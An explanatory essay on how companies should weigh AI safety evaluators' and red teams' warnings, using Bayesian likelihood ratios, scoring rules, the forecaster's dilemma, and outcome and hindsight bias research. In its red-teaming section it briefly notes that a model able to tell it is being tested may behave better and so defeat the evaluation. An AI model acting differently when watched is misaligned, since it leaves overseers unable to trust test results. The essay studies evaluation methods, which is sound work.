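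If 10% of models have serious faults, a warning from the discriminating evaluator raises the chance of a fault to 47%, a warning from the weak evaluator raises it to 18%, and a warning from the habitual warner raises it to 12.5%. A 47% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to delay a release and look harder, even though a good evaluator's warnings can be mostly false alarms, as with Evaluator A earlier.

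Even before anyone knows whether a fault exists, a warning about it should change both how likely the fault seems and how reliable the evaluator seems. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares ways to calculate these changes. In the simplest, from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either always right or answers at random. Suppose a company thinks each is equally likely and puts the chance of a particular fault at 10%. If the evaluator warns about the fault, the company should raise its estimate that the fault exists from 10% to 25% and lower its estimate that the evaluator is reliable from 50% to 17%. Trust falls because a reliable evaluator would have only a 10% chance of giving that warning, while a random one would have a 50% chance.

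If the fault is then confirmed, the estimate of the evaluator's reliability should jump to 67%. Executives who trusted an evaluator less after a surprising warning, and more once it came true, may have been reasonable both times. But the estimate can rise from 17% to 67% only if somebody finds out whether the fault exists, so a company that loses trust in the evaluator and then doesn't check can't discover its mistake. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither of the two main models they studied solves the problem of learning a source's reliability from its own reports.

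### What a red team's result can prove about a model

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI models. Kaur asks how well a test of 520 prompts can distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 from a model that does so half as often. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

If the test finds no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio for the more harmful model is 0.77. Someone who began at 50% should then put the chance that they have the more harmful model at 44%. If the test finds exactly one harmful answer, the ratio is 1.54 and the chance rises to 61%, so either result still leaves them unsure which model they have.

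Kaur calls the most that any single result can shift the odds, within a given testing budget, the "evidential ceiling". A clean result is the most reassuring one possible, so 0.77 is the limit for this test. Running more prompts can improve on that limit, but rescoring the answers can't. To make the odds ten times better, a tester needs a clean result on 458 prompts if the more harmful model fails once in 100 prompts, but on about 46,000 if it fails once in 10,000. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when that model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim to know which catastrophic risks are that rare.

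On a test of 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence if the more harmful model fails about 1.33 times in 1,000. Each then shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.4, in opposite directions. The harmful answer is stronger evidence when the failure rate is lower, and the clean result is stronger when the rate is higher. Kaur uses this to defend safety tests against critics who call them nearly worthless, and notes that at a failure rate of one in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer.

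That comparison is less surprising than it sounds. If the more harmful model fails once in 100 answers, it would give about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one would give two or three, so finding only one is reassuring, as Kaur's formulas show. A clean result can't cancel out an alarming discovery when the question is whether the model can do something dangerous at all, though a reader of the abstract could easily suppose otherwise. For that question, Kaur says, a failure that testers can reproduce may be very strong evidence, while a clean result is almost no evidence.

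Kaur's formula also covers red teams that change their attacks as they go. Their results are useful to the extent that they distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model improves the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. If another team also breaks 90% of unsafe models but breaks 85% of acceptable ones, five separate failed campaigns would together improve the odds less than eightfold. A team that broke 90% of both would provide no evidence by failing. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, but they show why a high success rate alone can't prove a red team's worth. A team that can break any model has the same problem as a habitual warner, because its successes don't help distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones.

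Kaur recommends measuring a method's success rate against unsafe models by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish the resulting rate. The rate will overstate how well the method works on a new model if that model can tell it is being tested and behaves better.

These results about the model also affect how harshly to judge an evaluator who reported no fault. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts will pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, even if the tester does everything right. If the model later causes trouble, the miss is weak evidence that the tester was careless, and it may be much better evidence that whoever approved a test of that size expected too much of it.

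### How far to trust the numbers

All these calculations treat the cases as independent, but often they aren't. Ten sound models might be ten versions of one model, which the evaluator checked once and then approved nine more times with little scrutiny. They would then count for little more than a single case, and the factor of 2,800 would fall to nearer 3. Prompts within a test can also be related. Developers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse its near-copies. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a test's effective size is only about 29% of its nominal size. The 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

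Evaluators may not be independent either. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a person who tends to repeat an expert's beliefs and is just as likely to do so when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Goldman proves that this person's agreement adds no evidence, even if they agree only some of the time. If three red teams use the same public prompts and all report no fault, their three reports may be little better evidence than one. A second team adds evidence if it runs its own tests, or if it looks for holes in the first team's reasoning and would have reported any it found.

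The calculations also assume that the rates are known, but for most AI evaluators nobody has measured them. The conclusion about sound models holds even if the rates are quite far off. If the discriminating evaluator really warned about 30% of sound models instead of 10%, the ten sound models would still multiply the odds against a habitual warner by nearly 900. The conclusion about a single catch is more sensitive to error, because 80% and 90% are so close. If the discriminating evaluator really caught 95% of faults, a catch would count in its favour, but only slightly. Reliable rates require cases where someone knows which models are faulty, and evaluators can get these by working on models with planted faults.

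### When one catch should count for a lot

A catch is weak evidence when bad evaluators would often have made it too. The same rule allows exceptions, so one catch can be enough if a bad evaluator would almost never have given that warning.

Goldman points out that many questions experts answer have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor choosing a treatment picks from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many. Nobody is likely to find the right answer to such questions by guessing. An outsider who couldn't have found it can still see that the patient recovered or the spacecraft landed.

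Suppose an evaluator warns that a coding assistant will show one customer's files to another, but only after a conversation passes a certain length, because of a fault in how it stores old messages. The company later finds exactly this. A good evaluator might have had a 20% chance of finding the fault, and someone making up detailed warnings perhaps a 0.1% chance of guessing it, so the likelihood ratio is 200. If the company had thought there was only a 1% chance that the evaluator was good, it should now think there is a 67% chance. A warning that "this assistant will have a serious privacy problem" would have justified a much smaller increase, since many people could have said it about many products.

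The evaluator's reasons matter as well as the detail, because the company can use them to check whether the fault arose as the evaluator described. An evaluator who was right about the leak but wrong about its cause deserves less credit. The company can also check the reasons before anything leaks.

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) makes a similar argument about science. If someone watches 99 tosses of a coin, reads the results back and then predicts heads for the next, most people would put the chance of heads at about a half. If someone predicts 99 tosses in advance and gets every one right, most people would trust the hundredth prediction almost completely, because the person evidently isn't guessing. A detailed warning is like a run of predictions, since each detail could have been wrong. Maher adds that anyone already certain that the method is no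 better than chance will learn nothing from its success.

Maher's historical example is the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who described three undiscovered elements in detail in 1871. Chemists were sceptical until one of the elements, gallium, was discovered a few years later and had the properties he had described. They then became much more confident about the other two, which were also found. Historians dispute how much the predictions mattered. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found little support for the standard story about them.

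Mendeleev's full record is also less impressive than the famous part. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, counts the three detailed successes, five lesser ones that Mendeleev mentioned in passing, and seven failures. The historian Eric Scerri had concluded that a success rate of about half was not outstanding. Stewart defends Mendeleev by giving the detailed predictions more weight and treating five of the failures as one repeated mistake about the structure of the table.

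Stewart is right about the weights, since a guesser could hardly have described gallium, while anyone can get a casual prediction wrong. Merging the failures is more debatable, because the three famous successes also came from one method and so, by the same reasoning, aren't independent. An evaluator's admirers could always find a way to merge its misses afterward, so people should agree beforehand on what counts as one case.

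Even a detailed warning can come true by luck when many evaluators are giving them. If guessers publish 1,000 detailed warnings, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of coming true, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A company impressed by a catch should find out how many equally detailed warnings the same evaluator has given, and how many other evaluators were giving them.

By this standard, the two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring earned some trust, but much less than gallium justified, because someone with no special insight could well have guessed the same. An email from them predicting the message board and the attack would have been a good reason to take their next email very seriously.

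## Why judging only after a disaster favours those who always warn

An evaluator's record on sound models is the best protection against habitual warners, but people who look at evaluators only after a disaster never see that record. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) think this kind of review is common in public debate, and their paper *Forecaster's Dilemma* studies its effect on forecasters. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers profiled economists who had predicted it, under headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so", and people credited those economists with superior ability.

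Forecasters who didn't warn can be treated much worse. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

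When forecasters expect to be judged only after a disaster, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Their evidence comes from statistics and economics, but the argument applies to anyone who states probabilities, including AI evaluators.

### How a good score goes wrong

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and states a probability *q*. The score the evaluator should expect is

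0.2 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.8 × *q*²

The first term covers the case where the fault exists, and the second covers the case where it doesn't. Stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 5% gives 0.18 and stating 90% gives 0.65. Lower scores are better, and stating 20% gives the lowest possible expected score.

If the company calculates scores only when a model turns out to be faulty, the second term disappears, leaving 0.2 × (1 − *q*)², which is smallest when *q* is 100%. A *q* of 100% would still give the lowest value even if the evaluator thought the chance of a fault was one in a million. Claiming certainty carries no penalty when the model is sound, because nobody calculates the score.

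Counting faulty models more heavily, while still counting sound ones, causes a milder version of the problem. Lerch and colleagues give a formula for the dishonest answer with the best expected score. If each faulty model counts ten times as much as a sound one, an evaluator who believes a model has a 5% chance of being faulty maximises their expected score by reporting 34%, and one who believes the chance is 20% does so by reporting 71%.

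### Twenty releases, one of them faulty

Suppose three evaluators assess the same 20 model releases, and one release has a serious fault. Evaluator A puts the risk at 90% every time. B puts it at 5% every time. C says 60% for the faulty release and for one sound one, and 2% for the other 18. These are their average Brier scores:

| Evaluator | All 20 releases | The faulty release | The 19 sound releases |
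|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.048 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.019 |

A is far behind over all the releases but comes first on the faulty release alone. A newspaper could truthfully report that A had put the danger at 90%, while C had said only 60% and B had dismissed it.

Reviewing evaluators only when things are going well is also a mistake. On the 19 sound releases, B ranks first because C raised one false alarm. A and B each said the same thing about every release, so neither could have told the company which release to worry about, yet each ranks first in one of the partial reviews.

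The full record clearly shows that A's forecasts are poor, but C's lead over B depends on a single release. If C had given the faulty release 2% and two sound ones 60%, C's score would have been 0.084, worse than B's. The company would need to see more faulty releases before concluding that C is better than someone who just quotes the base rate.

### The simulation and the economic forecasts

Lerch and colleagues showed the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise caused two-thirds of the variation. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another always predicted the long-run average of zero. A third, the "extremist", also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time.

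| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist did by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. An outcome usually ends up in the top 5% partly because noise pushed it upwards. Nobody can predict the noise, so the honest forecast tends to be too low in these cases, and the extremist's habitual error happens to offset the shortfall. The result was the same when the forecasters gave full ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

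The reversal went away when the noise was small enough. A red team that can make a model fail on demand is in this low-noise position, since its prediction will be nearly right whether or not the fault later causes a disaster. The dilemma is worst for faults that even a good evaluator can only call somewhat likely. Earthquakes are an extreme case, because the best methods can greatly raise the estimated probability and still leave it low.

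In a case study using real forecasts, Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that predicted US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. Over the whole period, the best was a model whose settings could drift as the economy changed. They then judged the models only on quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the total. For growth, a simpler model with fixed settings came first, although one of its wins was tiny (0.654 against 0.659, where lower is better). They say the simple model also came first for inflation, but their figures mostly favour a third model, which took unemployment and interest rates into account. Either way, the model that was best over the whole period no longer came first.

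On the restricted scores, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. Someone who looked only at these scores might have concluded, absurdly, that older information was more useful than newer information.

### Scoring the cases that matter most

Lerch and colleagues say that arguably the only remedy is to count every available case. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains how to sort those cases, using a supermarket's sales forecasts. If the supermarket looks only at items that sold nothing on a given day, it will find that every forecast was too high, even if the forecasts were perfect, because nobody can predict negative sales. Tichy advises grouping items by their forecast and then checking whether the average sales in each group match it.

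A company can do this with evaluators by grouping the releases to which an evaluator gave about the same probability of being faulty and checking how many were. A's 90% forecasts came true one time in 20. C's 60% forecasts came true one time in two, which is as close to 60% as two cases can get. B's 5% forecasts came true exactly 5% of the time. B therefore passes this check perfectly without distinguishing any release from another, so the company can't rely on this check alone.

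A company that cares much more about disasters than about small faults can use weighted scoring rules to reflect this in its scores without rewarding exaggeration. It asks for the probability that harm will exceed each of several levels, calculates a Brier score for each level, and gives the higher levels more weight. It fixes the weights in advance and applies them to every release, including those where no harm occurs.

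For example, a company might ask how likely a release is to harm more than 1,000 customers and how likely it is to harm more than 100,000, and count the second answer ten times as heavily. One evaluator always says 10% and 1%, and an alarmist always says 90% to both. Lower scores are better. If a release harms nobody, the first evaluator scores 0.011 and the alarmist 8.91. If it harms 200,000 people, the first scores 10.61 and the alarmist 0.11. Over 99 harmless releases and one such disaster, the totals are about 12 and 882. The alarmist still scores better on the disaster, but does much worse overall because the false alarms are counted too.

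This method can't change the ranking of A, B and C, because they answered a single yes-or-no question, which has no levels to weight. The company could still give extra weight to some releases, such as those with the most users, if it chose them before knowing which were faulty.

Weighted scores differ in what they measure. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, compared several for use on dangerous weather. One, used on its own, evaluates only the forecast of how severe the event would be if it happened. It would give the same score to an evaluator who thought a huge data leak was likely and one who thought it nearly impossible, if they agreed on how bad it would be. Allen and colleagues recommend other versions for high-impact events.

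Weighted scores also had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones when Lerch and colleagues tested how often each kind identified the better of two forecasts. At very extreme levels they could be worse, because if no event in the record is that extreme, the best score goes to whoever gave such events the lowest probability. In one simulation with 100 observations, some weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast that understated the extremes over the better one.

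This is a serious limit for AI, because the catastrophes people worry about most have not happened. A score that focused on them would rank the most dismissive evaluator first every year until one occurred. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because a company has no catastrophes to score. It can only score evaluators on lesser faults and decide how far that record carries over to catastrophes.

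### Why the most successful evaluator may not be the ablest

A company that counts every case could still go wrong by hiring the evaluator with the most impressive record. In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in which the most successful people are, on average, less able than those just below them. The website The Doctor Will See You Now describes the model as a game of 50 rounds with five million players. Each player had a level of skill and a level of dependence, meaning how much success or failure in one round affected the next.

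Suppose, to exaggerate the effect, that 1,000 skilled players each have a 90% chance of winning any of 50 independent rounds. Another 1,000 players have a 50% chance of winning the first round and then repeat that result 49 times. About five of the skilled players will win all 50 rounds, compared with about 500 of the others. An extreme result is therefore a sign that early luck decided the later rounds, since nearly everyone with a perfect record is mediocre, while everyone with exactly 45 wins is skilled.

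The model depends on observers not knowing how strongly success breeds success. Denrell and Liu say in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that the model would not apply to an industry where everyone knows this effect is strong, because observers would then learn nothing new about its strength from an extreme result.

Pop music seems to fit the pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach only about number 40 to 45. The acts with the best prospects for their next single were those that had reached somewhere between 22 and 30. Denrell and Fang had earlier found that economists who predicted extreme events well tended to be worse forecasters overall.

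The same process could easily benefit AI evaluators. An evaluator who makes one famous catch may get earlier access to the next model, more time with it and better recruits, and so make more catches than a more skilled rival. Nobody appears to have measured how strong this effect is. A company could reduce it by giving several evaluators equal access to the same models.

Fresh tests also help. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms in *When More Selection is Worse*, repeatedly replacing the worst-performing tenth. When each firm kept its initial luck and huge luck was fairly common, the share of skilled firms rose at first, then fell back towards a half. When each firm's luck changed every round, the share kept rising. When luck followed a bell curve, the share rose even if firms kept their initial luck. A long streak of catches that all came from one privileged relationship is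 therefore weaker evidence of skill than its length suggests.

### What evaluators say when they want to look good

So far we have assumed that evaluators say the same things however they are judged, but people who depend on their reputation may change what they say. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) uses two models of financial forecasters to show how.

Suppose everyone expects a new AI model to cause 20 serious incidents in its first year, and an evaluator's private tests point to 100. If the general expectation and the tests are equally reliable, the evaluator's best estimate is 60, halfway between them.

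In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputation, the company wants to know how good the evaluator's tests are. If the company hears "60" and assumes the evaluator is honest, it can work out that the tests pointed to 100. But the evaluator expects the true number to be nearer 60, which would make the tests look inaccurate. The evaluator looks better if it reports 40, which is closer to what everyone already believed, because the company will then infer that the tests pointed to 60.

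A company that understands this will stop taking reports at face value, but it still can't recover everything the evaluator knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that some information must be lost. They write that the desire to be seen as good forecasters turns analysts "into poor forecasters", and give an example in which the forecaster reports only "high" or "low".

Their other model is a contest with many entrants, where the closest forecast wins the prize. Everyone else's forecasts cluster around 20, so an entrant who is right about a number far from 20 shares the prize with fewer people. Each entrant therefore gives up a little accuracy by putting more weight on its own tests. With the same figures as before, the entrant in this example reports about 69. A company that knew the rules and the quality of the tests could work backwards from 69, but one that took it literally would expect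 too many incidents.

These results depend on the reputation model's assumption that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the market does. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate how far their estimates differ from the general view, because abler people's estimates tend to differ more from it.

The evidence from finance mostly favours the contest model. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies in which forecasters erred towards boldness, so that high forecasts tended to be too high. The reputation model has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when their judges assumed they were honest. The researchers also saw behaviour the standard theory had not predicted.

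If red teams respond as these forecasters do, the effect of praise will depend on how a company gives it. A prize for the most striking finding would encourage teams to overstate unusual results and neglect the faults everybody else is looking for. A team that depends on repeat contracts and isn't sure how good it is would move towards the general view of whether the model is safe, playing down any result that contradicts it, whether worrying or reassuring.

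Paying for each confirmed fault, with no penalty for wrong reports, works like a score that the company calculates only on faulty models, so a team does best by reporting everything it can think of. Requiring a demonstration that the developer can repeat would limit this, and would also make it harder to exaggerate in a contest. It wouldn't help much with warnings about what a model may do next year.

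Some of the models' assumptions also fail in AI evaluation. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters can't affect the outcome and don't care what anyone does with their forecasts, and everybody eventually learns the result. A red team's warning can stop a release, the team usually wants dangerous releases stopped, and people may never find out whether the warning was right. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes bias as a motive alongside reputation and competition, which comes closer to describing an evaluator who wants a release stopped or wants the developer's next contract.

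As a remedy, Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the company commit in advance to judging forecasts only by how far they were from the outcome. That makes 60 the best report again, but the company has to give up inferring afterwards what the evaluator must have known.

### When a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm

Supporters of a habitual warner might reply that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They could say that if a missed catastrophe does a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the company should prefer someone who never misses a catastrophe.

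Suppose that checking a release thoroughly costs $1 million and always finds and repairs any fault. A sensible company will check whenever the stated probability multiplied by the loss from a missed fault is more than $1 million. This is what it would pay in total, in checks and losses, by following each evaluator through the 20 releases:

| Loss from a missed fault | Following A | Following B | Following C |
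|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $20 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| $30 million | $20 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

When the loss is $100 million, even C's 2% is enough to justify checking, so the company checks everything whichever evaluator it follows. High stakes do justify acting on weak warnings, as the objection says, but they don't make A's warnings more accurate. In this example, following A never costs less than following B or C, whatever the size of the loss. A company that wants to check every release can do so without paying A.

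Lerch and colleagues rely on the more general point that, among forecasters with the same information, one who states the correct probabilities is the best choice for any rational user, whatever losses that user faces. Someone who fears catastrophe more than others should use the same forecast but act at a lower probability.

A might answer that executives don't act on a 2% warning, so an evaluator has to say 90% to get their attention. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI's executives went ahead with their tests after two employees complained about the monitoring. But the company can deal with it by deciding beforehand that any release with a risk above 1% gets a full check. Weather services already separate the forecast from the warning. Allen and colleagues note that these services consider how the public will respond, as well as how likely the event is, when deciding when to warn.

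Exaggeration is most harmful when the company can't check everything. If it had enough staff to check only two of the 20 releases, C's forecasts would lead it to the faulty one. With A's forecasts, it would have to choose two at random, with a 10% chance of finding the fault.

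## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

A company can score the probabilities an evaluator gives, but it also has to judge decisions that produce no score, such as what to test first or whether to recommend a delay. People tend to rate such decisions higher when they turn out well, even if luck alone determined the result. Psychologists have measured this tendency mostly with short stories about doctors.

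### One operation with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students judged 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

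The doctor and the students knew the same facts in both versions, so the students could learn nothing about the doctor's thinking from the result. They still rated the decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version, because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

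Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated the successes higher. The four students who believed they had ignored the results were all wrong.

Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. These were the average ratings:

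| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve and *d* is 1, a random person from the higher group will give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 76% of the time.

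Even after a failure, the average ratings stayed above zero, so people on the whole still thought the operation had been the right choice, but they were less sure of it. Nobody rated the decision without hearing a result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the doctor's ratings or failure lowered them. The same question for an AI evaluator is whether a lucky catch brings too much credit or an unlucky miss brings too much blame.

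Among people who said that results should not count, the effect was still 0.64, but there were only 44 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others thought that results should count, unlike the students in 1988. Reminding a manager who holds that view to be fair won't help, because the manager already thinks it is fair to judge by results.

The size of the effect varies a good deal between studies. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, about 680 people also rated a doctor's decision on a seven-point scale after reading one version. Ratings were only 0.4 to 0.5 points higher when the result was good, less than half the difference found in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues.

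### From the decision to the person

Rating one decision unfairly matters more if people also judge the decider unfairly, and Baron and Hershey tested whether they do. In one experiment, students predicted a doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 (the worst doctor in the United States) to 100 (the best). A good result raised the prediction by only 3.4 points on average, but it did so even after the researchers excluded students who thought results were relevant.

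In another experiment, which dealt directly with trust, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The students read about two choices and their results, then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. Of the 56 who read about two wins, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read about two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. The rest in both groups didn't change.

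In some versions the classmate started with the unknown deck and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested the unknown deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost had therefore made the better decisions. Students still tended to gain trust in the winner (13 against one) and lose trust in the loser (12 against three). Aiyer and colleagues mention a similar finding from finance, in which investment results changed people's trust in financial agents even though the results were due to chance.

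People even judge decisions by the results of options that nobody took. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, students thought better of someone's choice to turn down a gamble if the gamble would have lost. A company that delays a release on an evaluator's advice may likewise value the advice more if a rival's similar model then causes trouble.

Some judging by results can be reasonable outside the laboratory. Baron and Hershey point out that a result may be a clue to what the decider knew, especially when deciders have a motive to mislead. A company seldom knows everything its evaluator saw, so a catch can be a good reason to think better of the evaluator, as the likelihood ratios showed. The experiments removed this reason by giving participants all the relevant facts, so the remaining effect was outcome bias.

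### Why past events seem predictable

Hindsight bias affects the estimate behind a decision. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this bias. In the first, people read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four possible endings had been. One group read only the passage, while four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, which was false for three of them.

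People who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among people who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four stories, and the reported ending seemed likelier in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. People who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

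Part of the shift could be justified, since the result of one war is evidence about similar wars. So in the second experiment Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, participants guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. This third task is close to what a board does when it judges what its executives should have seen coming.

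Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil, using a plan registered in advance, and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. FORRT, a group that tracks replications, lists a further failure from 2024 in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Both failed studies dealt with depression and their summaries are worded almost identically, so they may come from the same data.

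Meta-analyses suggest that the effect is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the result and the estimates people gave, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. They calculated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, and of nobody in some conditions. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. Effects were smaller for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, and smaller for real events than for general-knowledge questions. An AI accident is both a bad outcome and a real event, so the average may overstate the bias that follows one.

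### Recalling a forecast and imagining one

One of the two main ways researchers measure hindsight bias is the recall design, in which people make a forecast, learn the result and then try to remember their forecast. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered having given higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

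In the hypothetical design, people who already know the result say what they would have forecast without knowing it, and the researchers compare their answers with the forecasts of people who don't know it. Fischhoff's second experiment used this design. The first group made no earlier forecast to remember, so faulty memory can't explain the gap between the two groups.

Written forecasts guard against people misremembering what they predicted, but they can't help those who never made a forecast. A director who joined after the accident, or a journalist writing about it, can only imagine what they would have thought beforehand.

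Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, used versions of both designs with the same 90 people. In one story, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical, and it then became either stronger or weaker. Before learning the results of such stories, people gave the true result an average chance of 50%. When they answered again after learning it, the average was 63%, although they had been told to disregard the result (*d* = 0.52). Each person also judged a story whose result they knew from the start, and the average for those stories was 59% (*d* = 0.36).

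### Who gains and who looks negligent

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a serious fault at 30% and recommends a delay, but the company releases the model anyway and the fault appears. Outcome bias would make the recommendation look wiser than if the model had been sound, even though the evidence and advice were the same. People would then think too highly of the evaluator, just as they would think too little of an evaluator whose advice led to an expensive delay that uncovered no fault.

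Hindsight bias mainly hurts people other than the evaluator who gave the warning. Once the fault seems to have been obvious, the executives who overruled the warning look negligent, as do any other evaluators who examined the model and said nothing. The bias may also reduce the credit given to the evaluator who warned, because predicting something obvious is unimpressive and an estimate of 30% starts to look too low.

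The first of these predictions is less certain than it looks, because a successful operation is good news, while a warning comes true only when something has gone wrong. People who feel bad about the accident may think less of the person who predicted it, and the surgery experiments can't show whether they do.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested judgments of negligence more directly in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. They told people about a farmer, Ms. Russel, who housed fruit pickers near a river that had flooded two years earlier. She expected no flood that year and spent the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that Ms. Russel was more negligent. They also blamed her more (*d* = 0.70) and wanted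 a heavier punishment (*d* = 1.18).

The answers suggest that the flood increased blame by making people think Ms. Russel had less reason to feel safe. But about two-thirds of the flood's effect on punishment did not depend on that belief. An executive who overrules a warning is in much the same position as Ms. Russel. After an accident, even directors who accept that the risk had looked small might call for the executive's dismissal.

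However, the different parts of hindsight bias don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to what had happened than they really were, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. A director could therefore wrongly remember having expected an accident and still not think the executives should have foreseen it.

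### From students to executives

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online. They read a few lines about a stranger, had no stake in the decision, and would never deal with that person again. None of them rated an AI evaluator. A company that has worked with an evaluator for years can look at earlier reports, so one result should matter less. It may also have ignored the evaluator's advice, which would give its executives a stake in who is judged right.

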